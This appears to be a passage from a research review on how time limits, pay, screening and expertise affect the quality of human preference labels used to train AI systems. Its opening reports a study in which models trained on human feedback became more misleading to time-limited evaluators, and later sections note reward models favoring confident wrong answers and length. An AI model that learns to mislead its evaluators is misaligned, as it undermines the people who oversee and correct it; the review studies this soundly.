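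The specific reward for passages came from judgments people made without a time limit, yet the model trained on it still became more misleading. The reward model may have added its own distortions. In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness itself, and the resulting models misled people far less often.

Wen and colleagues never varied their time limits. Their experiment shows that accuracy under a fixed limit falls as outputs become more persuasive, but not how a longer limit would affect it. *QuALITY*'s untimed readers suggest there was room for improvement on the passages, although they didn't have a persuasive wrong argument in front of them. The fall in accuracy also means that a team can't set a time limit once and keep it, because a limit that worked on an early model's responses may be too short for its successor's.

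### Longer sessions

Giving each comparison more time lengthens the working session unless annotators do fewer comparisons. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each judged 60 pairs of 450-word stories. The median pair took 5.2 minutes, or about five hours of work per person. Individual annotators' medians ranged from under two minutes to almost seven.

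The researchers checked for fatigue by plotting each annotator's speed over the 60 pairs. One fast annotator, a professional reader, kept a steady pace and showed no sign of rushing. Excluding that person's judgments changed the overall result about as much as excluding those of much slower annotators. But a tired annotator can keep the same pace while noticing less, and the researchers had no known answers to check the judgments against.

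Practice can also hide fatigue. In the 90-second experiment by Parrish and colleagues, accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points between a worker's first ten questions and the last ten, so learning the task more than made up for any harm from fatigue.

The effect of fatigue on preference labels depends on whether tired annotators err at random or mostly fall back on the same cues, such as length or a soothing tone. If they rely on the same cues, long shifts would add to the error they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain could also carry over from other work, such as labeling harmful content before comparing responses.

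Most public evidence about annotator strain comes from people who label harmful content. Preference datasets rarely record breaks, workload or time on task, so outsiders can't easily test whether strain affects preference judgments. But many include timestamps, and where a dataset also identifies its annotators, researchers could at least check whether their preference for longer responses grows during a session.

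### When there is no settled preference

Extra time can help only if the annotator has something to work out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels don't reflect a settled preference. People may answer only because the task requires it, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever catches their attention.

The researchers' evidence comes from people who gave different answers to the same question. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for AI responses, they found 44 cases in which an annotator had scored identical responses at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave the same routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as reflecting no real preference and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. In PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, they compared each annotator's ratings of prompts that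 meant the same thing in different words. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, and that they varied with wording and content. That makes pure carelessness unlikely, but more time might still help, because someone can pass an attention check and still hurry through a difficult prompt. The researchers list time pressure as a cause of snap judgments but didn't vary it, so their data can't separate annotators who had no preference from those who hadn't had time to form one.

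The data also consist of scores, which can drift without changing which of two responses a person prefers. The researchers accept that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better. The methotrexate comparison is one of these cases, since an annotator can settle it by reading the leaflet for a few minutes. Spending five minutes on two equally good greetings would reveal nothing, and might only encourage the annotator to invent a reason for choosing one.

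A team could test whether extra time uncovers a preference by randomly assigning annotators a short or long time limit and showing them the same pairs twice, some days apart. If annotators with the long limit repeat their choices no more often than the others, the extra time probably isn't uncovering a preference. If they do repeat them more often, the team would still need some reference judgments to know whether the choices are right.

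## What the summarization projects changed and what improved

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI ran three projects that trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, news articles and finally whole books. The researchers described in detail how they found shallow judging in their data and tried to fix it. In the first two projects, they also measured how often annotators made the same choices as they did. The projects weren't designed to test the effect of giving annotators more time, and the researchers changed many things at once.

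### Fast labels and copied sentences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Annotators picked the best of four summaries, so they could compare more options for each text they read. Scale AI, a labeling company, supplied the annotators and had to return labels quickly because the researchers kept updating the reward model while the summarizer was still training. The usual turnaround was about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). This made quality control hard, though it didn't limit the time for each choice. By the time Scale identified a poor annotator, some of that person's labels might already have gone into the reward model.

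After 60,000 labels, the summarizer had learned mainly to copy. It took about 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries verbatim from the post, and 98% of those in its news summaries verbatim from the article. By a majority vote of three, annotators preferred the model's summary to the human-written one for 96% of Reddit posts. They also preferred the post's first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time. The researchers disagreed, because they found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

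OpenAI's explanation is that annotators wanted to work quickly and could do so by picking whichever summary copied from the source text. Recognizing a copied sentence takes much less effort than working out whether a paraphrase is true.

The shortcut was also partly right, because copied summaries were more often accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying model made only claims that the post supported, compared with 8 from a model trained only on human-written summaries. The latter often swapped people's names. Annotators had instructions to penalize invented information but none about copying, so a careful annotator could have had good reasons to choose the copied summary.

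To check the labels, two researchers judged 100 sets of summaries that five annotators had already judged. On Reddit posts, a researcher and an annotator picked the same summary 38% of the time, give or take 5 points, when random picks would match 25% of the time. Two researchers matched 61% of the time, and two annotators 46%. (The paper's main text gives 46% as the rate between researchers and annotators, but its detailed table assigns that number to pairs of annotators.)

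The order of these agreement rates suggests what kind of error annotators made. If they shared the researchers' standard but slipped at random, two annotators should match each other less often than either matches a steadier researcher. Ziegler and colleagues found this pattern in a task where annotators chose the happiest continuation of a story. Annotators matched researchers 44% of the time and each other 38%. On Reddit summaries, annotators matched each other more often than they matched researchers, as we would expect if they shared a criterion that the researchers didn't. The margins of error are wide, so this is only suggestive.

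Scale's quality checks might not have caught a preference for copying. The company mixed in test questions on which several trusted annotators had agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. If the trusted annotators also favored copying, freelancers who did the same would have passed.

### A new way of working

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the Reddit posts again but changed the labeling process. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, alongside a few annotators, and discussed their disagreements. They then wrote instructions that ranked the qualities of a good summary, with capturing the essence of the post first.

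New annotators then received paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept people who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. After that, 10–20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the team could find disagreements and use them as feedback. Annotators could also ask questions in a chat room or on video calls. The team replaced the 30-minute turnaround with large batches, which gave it time to check the work.

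OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, however many summaries they judged, according to its *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Hourly pay also removes the reward for skimming that comes with a flat fee per comparison. Annotators still didn't have unlimited time, because slow ones could fail the screening.

Before seeing the post or comparing its summaries, annotators wrote a "naive interpretation" of each summary, saying what it seemed to mean. Someone who already knows the post can fill gaps in a summary without noticing them. In one example, a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left years ago and she may cry in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary mentioned only the crying and the risk of offending the mother-in-law. This makes sense to someone who has read the post, but other readers couldn't tell that it concerns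 a wedding dress.

This step takes extra time, but it gives annotators evidence they wouldn't otherwise have. Stiennon and colleagues say it exposed ambiguities that annotators might have missed if they had read the post first. They didn't publish a comparison of labels made with and without it.

Some choices were still hard. The other summary in the wedding example covered more of the post but wrongly said the woman doubted whether to try on dresses at all. Four annotators chose it, and three chose the accurate but incomplete summary.

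### Comparing the agreement rates

In the second project, annotators matched researchers 77% of the time and researchers matched each other 73% of the time. The 77% is not directly comparable with the earlier 38%, because annotators now chose between two summaries instead of four, so random guessing would give 50%. The table therefore also shows, in brackets, each rate rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

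| Reddit summaries | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% (0) | 50% (0) |
| Annotator and researcher | 38% ± 5 (0.17) | 77% ± 2 (0.54) |
| Two researchers | 61% ± 5 (0.48) | 73% ± 4 (0.46) |
| Two annotators | 46% ± 2 (0.28) | 69% ± 2 (0.37) |

On the adjusted scale, researchers agreed with each other about equally in both projects, while agreement between annotators and researchers roughly tripled. The adjustment is rough because picking the best of four summaries is a different task from picking the better of two, and the summaries came from different models. But the change of format alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

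The margins of error around the annotators' 77% and the researchers' 73% overlap, so the difference doesn't show that the annotators judged better. The 2020 rates in the table come from comparisons between summaries by one small model, for which the team had the most researcher labels. Across all the comparisons used to train the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues estimate that annotators matched researchers 73% of the time.

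Annotators now agreed with researchers more often than with each other, which is consistent with random errors in applying a shared standard. The pattern was less clear over the whole training set, where the two rates were almost equal, at 73% and 72%.

The annotators also no longer favored copying more than the researchers did. On the small model's summaries, always picking the summary that copied more would have matched the annotators' choices 58% of the time and the researchers' 62% of the time. Training on the new labels also didn't push the summarizers strongly toward copying. The share of word pairs in the summaries that also appeared in the post in the same order fell from 49% to 46% for the larger model and rose from 49% to 53% for the smaller one.

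### Where more effort helped less

Annotators' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the best on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries by the same trained model. Researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on those, so training annotators to judge more like researchers could not have raised agreement much further.

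On comparisons that enough annotators had judged, taking the majority choice of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If each annotator independently had a 72% chance of matching the researcher on every comparison, the majority would have matched 81% of the time. The gain may have been smaller because annotators shared some errors, because some comparisons were harder than others, or because the researchers themselves were inconsistent. The team usually bought one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

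Discussion had the largest effect. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had talked over, which suggests that many of their disagreements arose because one person had missed something or weighed it differently, rather than from fixed differences in taste. But people also give way in discussions for other reasons, such as deferring to a confident colleague, and there was no independent answer to check the result against. Discussion also adds a second reader's evidence as well as time.

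Discarding weaker labels didn't improve the reward model. Annotators had marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, and low-confidence labels helped less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. Even labels that are right only 65% of the time carry some information, as long as their errors are random. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

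However, these tests could miss a bias that most of the annotators shared, because the team measured the reward model's accuracy against other labels from the same annotators. The test labels would contain that bias too, so removing biased training labels could even have lowered the score.

### Why time can't take all the credit

The researchers changed the pay, screening, training, instructions and feedback together, and added the naive interpretations and slower batches. No group of annotators got only some of these changes. Neither paper reports how long annotators spent on each comparison, so it isn't clear how much the time budget grew. Stiennon and colleagues say only that the training data took thousands of annotator hours and a lot of researcher time. Two thousand hours over their roughly 65,000 comparisons would be just under two minutes each.

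The models also differed. The 2019 summarizer that copied heavily had not been trained on human-written summaries. When Ziegler and colleagues started from a model that had been trained on them and applied the same human preference training, only 6% of its sentences on Reddit posts were copies. All the 2020 summarizers started from models trained on human-written summaries, so better labels can't be the only reason copying dropped.

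Some of the earlier choices may not have been mistakes. For news, the better-trained annotators of 2020 still preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. The researchers examined 143 of these comparisons and found 20 in which annotators had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. News sites had often written these summaries for readers who could already see the headline. The researchers concluded that the annotators had judged reasonably.

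The new process also didn't remove the annotators' preference for longer summaries, and the summarizers learned to write up to the length limit. People preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, or 65% after the researchers adjusted for length. The researchers' choices correlated with length about as strongly as the annotators' did, so training annotators to agree with researchers gave them no reason to stop favoring longer summaries.

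The third project dealt with length by asking annotators to judge how well each summary used the length it had, so that a 100-word summary didn't lose merely because a 200-word one included more. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, found that length then had no significant effect on judged quality. The new instruction is a plausible cause because many of the annotators had also worked on the second project, although the texts had changed too.

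### When reading everything takes twelve hours

Those texts were whole books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. Annotators took an average of more than 12 hours to read one and more than an hour to summarize it. Wu and colleagues estimate that this is over 50 times as long as one of the short tasks they used instead. In the time it took to collect 100,000 short judgments and example summaries, annotators could have read and summarized at most 2,000 books.

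The researchers therefore split the work. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words, and a model summarized each passage. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries for the model to summarize again, and repeated the process until one summary of the whole book remained. Annotators compared summaries at each level using only the text the model had just summarized, which was a passage from the book at the lowest level and a set of model-written summaries at higher levels. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents this as a way for AI models to help people evaluate work that would otherwise take too long to evaluate.

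A passage took about 2.5 minutes to read, and each comparison took another 1.5, so reading a passage and making only one comparison would have taken four minutes. Annotators usually made three comparisons among three summaries of the same passage, which brought the average down to 1.8 minutes per comparison.

Reading a passage carefully doesn't help if the important evidence is somewhere else. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the model's summary called this a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter shows that the request was for a dance. An annotator who had only the passage could spend an hour on it and still accept the mistake. Mystery novels pose a similar problem because a detail that looks trivial in an early chapter may later solve the case.

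Errors could also build up from one level to the next, since an annotator might rightly approve a faithful summary of a summary that was already wrong. Annotators agreed with each other less when they found their source summaries less coherent. Wu and colleagues considered letting annotators go back to the book when something looked confusing, but this would have complicated their system and made the task harder.

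For the final test, the researchers did pay for full readings. They chose 40 of the most popular books of 2020, and two annotators read each one, wrote a summary of it, and rated the models' summaries and each other's. At 12 hours each, the 80 readings come to about 960 hours, enough time for about 32,000 passage comparisons.

The two readers of a book agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model-written summary was better, compared with 72% for annotators in the Reddit project. Reading the full book may not explain the higher agreement. The book summaries came from models of very different sizes and kinds of training, so many of the choices may have been easy.

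The readers' reports are better evidence of what full reading adds. The readers found that models often confused characters or credited one person with another's actions, and that a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. They also rated the whole-book summaries lower than annotators had rated summaries at any single stage of the split task. But Wu and colleagues didn't report how often people who had read the whole book would have reversed the choices that annotators made from passages alone, so the shortcut's effect on label accuracy remains unknown.

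## Annotator time and expertise in assistant training

Annotators who judge summaries can check them against the source text, but those who judge an AI assistant's answers usually have no such text. Users ask about any subject, the answers can run to several paragraphs, and annotators often have to look elsewhere to check whether a claim is true.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Only 4.2% of the user prompts used for its reward model asked for a summary. Almost half asked for new text such as a story, and others asked for facts, ideas or conversation. To count invented facts, the researchers used tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, so annotators could check the answer against the prompt. An annotator judging an answer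 to a question about methotrexate would have no comparable text to check. On the tasks the researchers used, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for the original GPT-3.

### InstructGPT and the cost of reading

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. It screened candidates on whether they flagged sensitive text and ranked responses as the researchers did, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts and named the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognize sensitive speech. The screening did not test knowledge of medicine or law, but the researchers generally told annotators to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. This prevents some guessing, but only if annotators realize what they don't know. For example, an annotator who finds an accurate page about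 methotrexate, but for the wrong disease, would see no reason to skip the prompt.

To save reading time, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The number of responses an annotator reads per comparison is

$$\frac{K}{K(K-1)/2} = \frac{2}{K-1}$$

With two responses, this is 2. With nine, it is 0.25, an eighth as much reading.

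Ranking nine responses gets more comparisons out of the same annotator time, but the 36 comparisons it produces aren't independent. If an annotator misses a dangerous dose in one response and ranks that response first, the oversight can make eight comparisons wrong. The dependence also led to overfitting when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together and trained the reward model on them for a single pass. They instead processed the comparisons from each prompt as one group.

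Before ranking responses, annotators had to score each one's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They agreed with each other on 72.6% (±1.5) of comparisons, while a second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3% (±1.3). Screening therefore didn't produce higher agreement. The unscreened group may have relied more on the same surface cues, or may have had easier comparisons. To save money, the team collected only one label for most training comparisons, so it couldn't use a majority vote to catch mistakes.

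The instructions could also lead careful annotators to make bad choices, which more time would not have corrected. While collecting training data, the researchers asked annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness first, though a much more helpful answer could still beat a slightly more truthful one outside high-stakes areas such as medical advice. Under the training rule, an annotator could have known the methotrexate dose was wrong and still chosen the longer answer. The researchers suspect that another instruction, to reward answers that admit uncertainty, taught InstructGPT to hedge on simple questions.

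### Anthropic's assistant and pay per task

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to hold conversations with Anthropic's models and choose between two responses at each turn. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. Annotators chose the topics, so they could stay with subjects they knew, although the team discouraged repetition.

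Anthropic sent its high-priority tasks to about 30 "select" workers. Roughly half came from Upwork, where the company could easily pay by the hour, and the rest from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where it paid per task. The Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a week, or about four to six times as many per person as the Upwork workers. Bai and colleagues say this was because Mechanical Turk workers took on more tasks and their pay encouraged quicker conversations. They also found it easier to encourage very high-quality interactions on platforms with hourly pay.

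Mixing fast and slow annotators also gives the fast ones more influence on the reward model. Someone who spends two minutes on each comparison produces thirty labels an hour, while someone who spends ten minutes produces six, so an hour of the faster annotator's work has five times the influence. A company can therefore pay some people to work carefully and still end up with a dataset made mostly of quick judgments.

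Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful", and its expanded instructions asked them to fact-check specific claims and warned that the assistant often invented websites. The researchers still did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. Clicking the link would have exposed the problem in seconds, but a worker paid per task earned nothing extra for doing so. The researchers didn't test whether pay was the reason.

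On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's workers and researchers chose the same response about 63% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues estimated 73% agreement for summaries. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, those rates are 0.26 and 0.46. Anthropic had selected workers by spot-checking their writing, hoping that good writers would also judge well, and had not filtered them by label quality. The sample may also have been unusually hard, since the reward model did worse on it than on the full test set.

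Filtering workers by agreement could have removed people for discussing difficult topics. When Anthropic had workers review each other's conversations, those who discussed such topics often got lower agreement scores.

The largest reward model's judgments matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' did, as would be expected if many of the workers' mistakes were random and canceled out in training. But the reward model still favored answers that sounded authoritative. In its three most confident mistakes on a separate test, it chose a thorough but misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance. One answer about US presidential elections said there were 270 electors and that a candidate needed at least 250 votes. The real numbers are 538 and 270. Anthropic's researchers had written these answers, and the reward model had trained only on answers written by AI models,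 which may have made them harder to judge.

### WebGPT and answers with sources

OpenAI had already tried a slower approach in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained a model to search the web and answer questions from Reddit, quoting passages from the pages it used. Annotators spent about ten minutes on each comparison, over five times as long as those who compared summaries of book passages. At that rate, the project's 21,500 comparisons would have taken about 3,600 hours.

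OpenAI paid these annotators by the hour and first gave them a paid trial of a few hours, in which the researchers checked their work by hand. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. For each answer, an annotator rated how trustworthy its sources were and marked which claims they supported. The annotator then compared the two answers on several qualities and made an overall choice. For most of the project, however, every step except the overall choice was optional 90% of the time, so annotators may not have examined each claim this closely.

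Nakano and colleagues asked annotators whether the answer's claims were supported by a reliable source or common knowledge, and did not require them to research independently whether the claims were true. They thought independent research would be too difficult and subjective, and noted that checking facts often takes expertise even with a search engine. Quoted sources make the task easier for a generalist, who only has to compare a claim with a passage. Because the model does the searching, the annotator can use the ten minutes to read the evidence.

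But a claim can have a source and still be wrong for the user. If the long methotrexate answer quoted the page about choriocarcinoma, a generalist could check the quotation, correctly rate the source as trustworthy, and still approve the daily dose.

WebGPT's annotators agreed with the researchers' choice of answer 74% of the time and with each other's 73% of the time, close to the rates for Reddit summaries. Their task had more to check, but the project had no group with less time or without sources, so we can't tell how much either helped. The reward model learned only from the overall choices, and also training it to predict some of the other ratings didn't significantly improve its accuracy. If the extra steps improved the labels, they probably did so by making annotators look more closely before choosing.

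### Matching annotators to subjects

More recent projects have tried to assign prompts to annotators who know the subject. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Nvidia dataset of 40,476 comparisons, and specialists judged more than half of them.

| Subset | Comparisons | Share | Extra requirement for annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | None |
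| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | 12.2% | Degree in a relevant subject |
| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | Work experience in software engineering |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | 19.9% | Fluency in the language |

As in Nvidia's earlier project, several people judged each comparison and explained their choice. They could search the web to check facts but could not use AI tools.

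The best reward models trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a model can tell good answers from bad ones. The best reward models in the papers that introduced those tests scored 70.1% and 64.3%. Part of the improvement came from starting with a newer language model. When Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model on other public datasets, the best results were about 5 percentage points lower on each test than with the new data.

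Even those 5 points don't measure the value of specialists, because the new dataset is also more than four times the size of Nvidia's previous one and has longer conversations. The researchers never had specialists and generalists judge the same prompts. The highest RM-Bench score came from a reward model trained only on the multilingual subset, whose annotators qualified by language rather than technical knowledge.

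RM-Bench also measures how much a reward model favors longer answers. The reward model trained on the general, science and code subsets preferred a concise correct answer to a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, this fell to 59.8%. For the multilingual reward model, it fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Adding labels from scientists and engineers therefore did not stop the first reward model from favoring longer answers. It may have learned this from generalists, who supplied 57% of its comparisons. The multilingual labels also came from a different supplier, whose annotators gave milder judgments, so we can't attribute the difference between the two models to the annotators' qualifications.

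A reward model trained only on the code labels did poorly on the coding parts of both tests, scoring 65.5% and 54.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because they had asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the tests measured only correctness. A company that wants a specialist to find bugs has to make that the priority in its instructions.

### The move toward specialist hiring

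In September 2025, xAI announced that it would expand its team of specialist "AI tutors" tenfold, in fields including science, finance and medicine. Business Insider reported that the company had laid off about 500 annotators and told them it no longer needed most of its generalists. The announcement praised the specialists' value but gave no figures to support this, so it is evidence that xAI expected more from specialists but doesn't establish how much better their labels were.

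Companies also still use people to judge everyday conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation, describes hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They read the user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of responses. Writing the summary gives contractors a reason to read the prompt closely, but it doesn't help them check whether an answer is true.

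These details come from internal documents and a person who works with the prompts. OpenAI told Cox that it removes personal information from conversations before contractors see them, and Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. According to one of the OpenAI guides, an excellent response is accurate, helpful, clear, natural and "appropriately warm". Contractors are therefore right to consider tone, but it is difficult to make sure they still notice when a pleasant response is wrong.

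### How timers and pay cut into checking

Workers for a Google contractor have described having less time for such checks. In September 2025, the Guardian reported that one rater's time limit for reading, fact-checking and scoring responses of around 500 words each had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15. Google told the newspaper that these ratings are one of many sources of information about how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models. If so, the immediate risk is that Google misjudges its products, rather than that it trains them on rushed labels.

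Halving a time limit can reduce the time annotators have for checking by much more than half. An average comparison in *HelpSteer3-Preference* has about 2,600 characters of earlier conversation and two responses of about 1,700 characters each, which is roughly 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading. If scoring the responses and explaining the choice takes another three minutes, annotators have only the time beyond those seven minutes for checking.

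| Time limit | Reading and writing | Left for checking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 7 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 7 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |

Reading and writing take the same time under any limit, so a shorter limit reduces only the time for checking. Cutting the limit from 30 minutes to 15 removes almost two-thirds of that time. The remaining eight minutes are enough to find the methotrexate leaflet, but perhaps not to check every claim in a full-page answer. Longer answers take more time to read and usually contain more claims, so a company that keeps the same limit as its assistant's answers grow longer is reducing the time for checking.

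A generous time limit doesn't help much if the pay rewards speed. If a company pays a flat fee based on 15 minutes of work, an annotator who skips the checks and finishes in 7 minutes can earn more than twice as much per hour as one who uses the full time. Even with hourly pay, a manager can bring back the pressure to hurry by setting a quota or dropping slow workers, so that annotators can't safely use all the time they're allowed.

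### Annotators who use AI

Some annotators save time by having an AI model do the work. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which employ more than ten thousand people. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One of the three admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter. Another said they saw AI use "all the time". These accounts show that some annotators use AI, but not how many labels are affected.

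Mercor, a company that supplied two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts ban the use of language models on projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. An internal document told the people who review other contractors' work not to use AI themselves, and not to rely on AI detectors because they are unreliable. Reviewers look for signs of AI use such as repeated words, certain punctuation and very fast work. An annotator can easily hide fast work by getting an answer from AI in seconds and letting the clock run, so long recorded working times don't show that anyone spent the time judging.

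Annotators' use of AI is especially risky because it can turn separate mistakes into a shared one. When 90% of careful annotators chose the correct methotrexate answer, it scored 2.2 higher than the dangerous one. If 30% of annotators instead follow an AI model that picks the longer, dangerous answer, only 63% of labels favor the correct answer and its lead falls to 0.5. If half do, the share falls to 45% and the dangerous answer scores higher. Annotators who use the same AI model could agree very often, so a company that checks only agreement might reward them.

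When annotators use AI, the company pays for human judgment but gets judgments it could have bought directly from an AI model. It also can't tell which labels provide an independent check on its assistant. The labels won't always be worse, since a good model may give the correct weekly schedule for methotrexate when a generalist doesn't know it.

A few annotators who choose at random would do less damage. Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and said they either chose randomly without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst response. If one label in twenty on the methotrexate pair were random, the correct answer's lead would fall only from 2.2 to 2.0, or to 1.8 if those labels always favored the worse answer. The contractor doubted that their choices made much difference among hundreds of other raters, and this arithmetic suggests they were probably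 right for a reward model trained on all the raters' labels.

Annotators' use of AI also weakens written explanations, one of the better checks on shallow judging. A convincing explanation used to take effort to invent, so it offered some evidence that the annotator had read both responses. An AI model can now write one in seconds, including a plausible reason for choosing the wrong answer. A company could instead mix in comparisons that have known answers but that AI models tend to get wrong, or ask annotators to explain their choices in a live conversation. Both would take time from people who know the subject well enough to recognize a bad explanation.

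## What specialists catch that generalists miss

A pharmacist reading the long methotrexate answer would probably stop at the words "every day" and may not need to look anything up to doubt them. A generalist doesn't know which claims could be dangerous, and may spend eight minutes confirming side effects and never check the dosing schedule.

Knowledge also helps annotators weigh the errors they find. Suppose the short answer misspelled the drug's name. A generalist who noticed both the misspelling and the daily dose might count one mistake in each answer, while a pharmacist would recognize that the misspelling is minor but the daily dose could fatally poison the patient.

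Some of this advantage is speed, which generalists could make up for with more time. In the drift-diffusion model, a specialist who gathers evidence twice as fast as a generalist is as accurate after one minute as the generalist is after four. If speed were the only difference, a company could choose whichever was cheaper, hiring specialists or giving generalists more time. But a generalist who can't tell good evidence from bad may not catch up in any amount of time a company would pay for.

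### Half an hour with a search engine

GPQA, a graduate-level science test, is the clearest evidence that extra time doesn't always make up for a lack of knowledge. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions to be hard to answer with a web search. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts scored 34%, despite averaging more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting problems they identified afterwards.

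We can use these scores to roughly estimate how accurate each group's preference labels would be. If people guessed at random among the four options whenever they didn't know or find the answer, the non-experts knew or found the answer to 12% of the questions and the experts to 53%. If the same people compared a right response with a wrong one, and picked at random when they didn't know the answer, the non-experts would choose correctly 56% of the time and the experts 77%.

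Surface cues would make the difference between experts and non-experts more serious. If length or a confident tone led 60% of the people who didn't know which response was right to choose the wrong one, accuracy would fall to 47% for the non-experts and 72% for the experts. Collecting more labels would then make the non-experts' majority vote less accurate, while still improving the experts'.

GPQA probably overstates the gap between specialists and generalists on ordinary prompts, because its writers tried to make the questions hard to answer with a search engine. An ordinary prompt like the methotrexate question can be answered from a leaflet. The often-used Diamond subset overstates the gap further, since it keeps only the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

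The experts also answered about a third of the questions in the full set incorrectly, even in their own fields, so one specialist's label is a poor reference judgment for a question this hard.

### Translators and crowdworkers

Translation is a closer parallel to preference annotation because in both, people judge finished text, and fluent writing can hide mistakes. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators score the same translations of news articles from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). For each of two language pairs, they compared ten sets of translations, most by machines and a few by people.

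The crowdworkers hardly distinguished between the sets of English-to-German translations. Their average scores ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The professionals ranked the three human translations in the top three places. The crowdworkers ranked two of them in the top two places but put the other fifth, behind two machine systems.

Linguists had produced that fifth-ranked version by paraphrasing an existing translation as heavily as they could. Freitag and colleagues take its low rank as a sign that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. OpenAI's annotators took a similar shortcut in 2019, when they preferred summaries that copied sentences from the post.

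The professionals' different ranking wasn't necessarily right, so Freitag and colleagues had a separate group of professional translators mark the errors in each passage and assign each one a category and severity. A major error usually carried a penalty of 5 points, a minor one 1 point, and a minor punctuation error 0.1.

For Chinese to English, the professionals' scores ordered the ten sets exactly as the error marks did, apart from one tie. The crowdworkers' scores reversed 18 of the 45 pairs. For English to German, the crowdworkers' scores reversed only 4 pairs, and the professionals' scores reversed 1.

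The professionals may have done better partly because three of them scored each passage, while only one crowdworker did. The translators who marked errors might also share the other professionals' tastes. But taste is unlikely to explain the whole result, because these translators had to point to specific words, and mistranslations and other accuracy errors accounted for most of the points lost.

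*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes the same leniency in an earlier project covering 11 languages, where crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did and corrected very little when editing them.

### Four labels for each comparison

MultiPref allows a more direct comparison of how specialists and generalists judge AI answers. It contains 10,461 comparisons of responses from six models, covering 5,323 different prompts by Kaufmann and colleagues' count. Most of the prompts were open-ended requests from real users. Each comparison has labels from two ordinary crowdworkers and two annotators screened for expertise.

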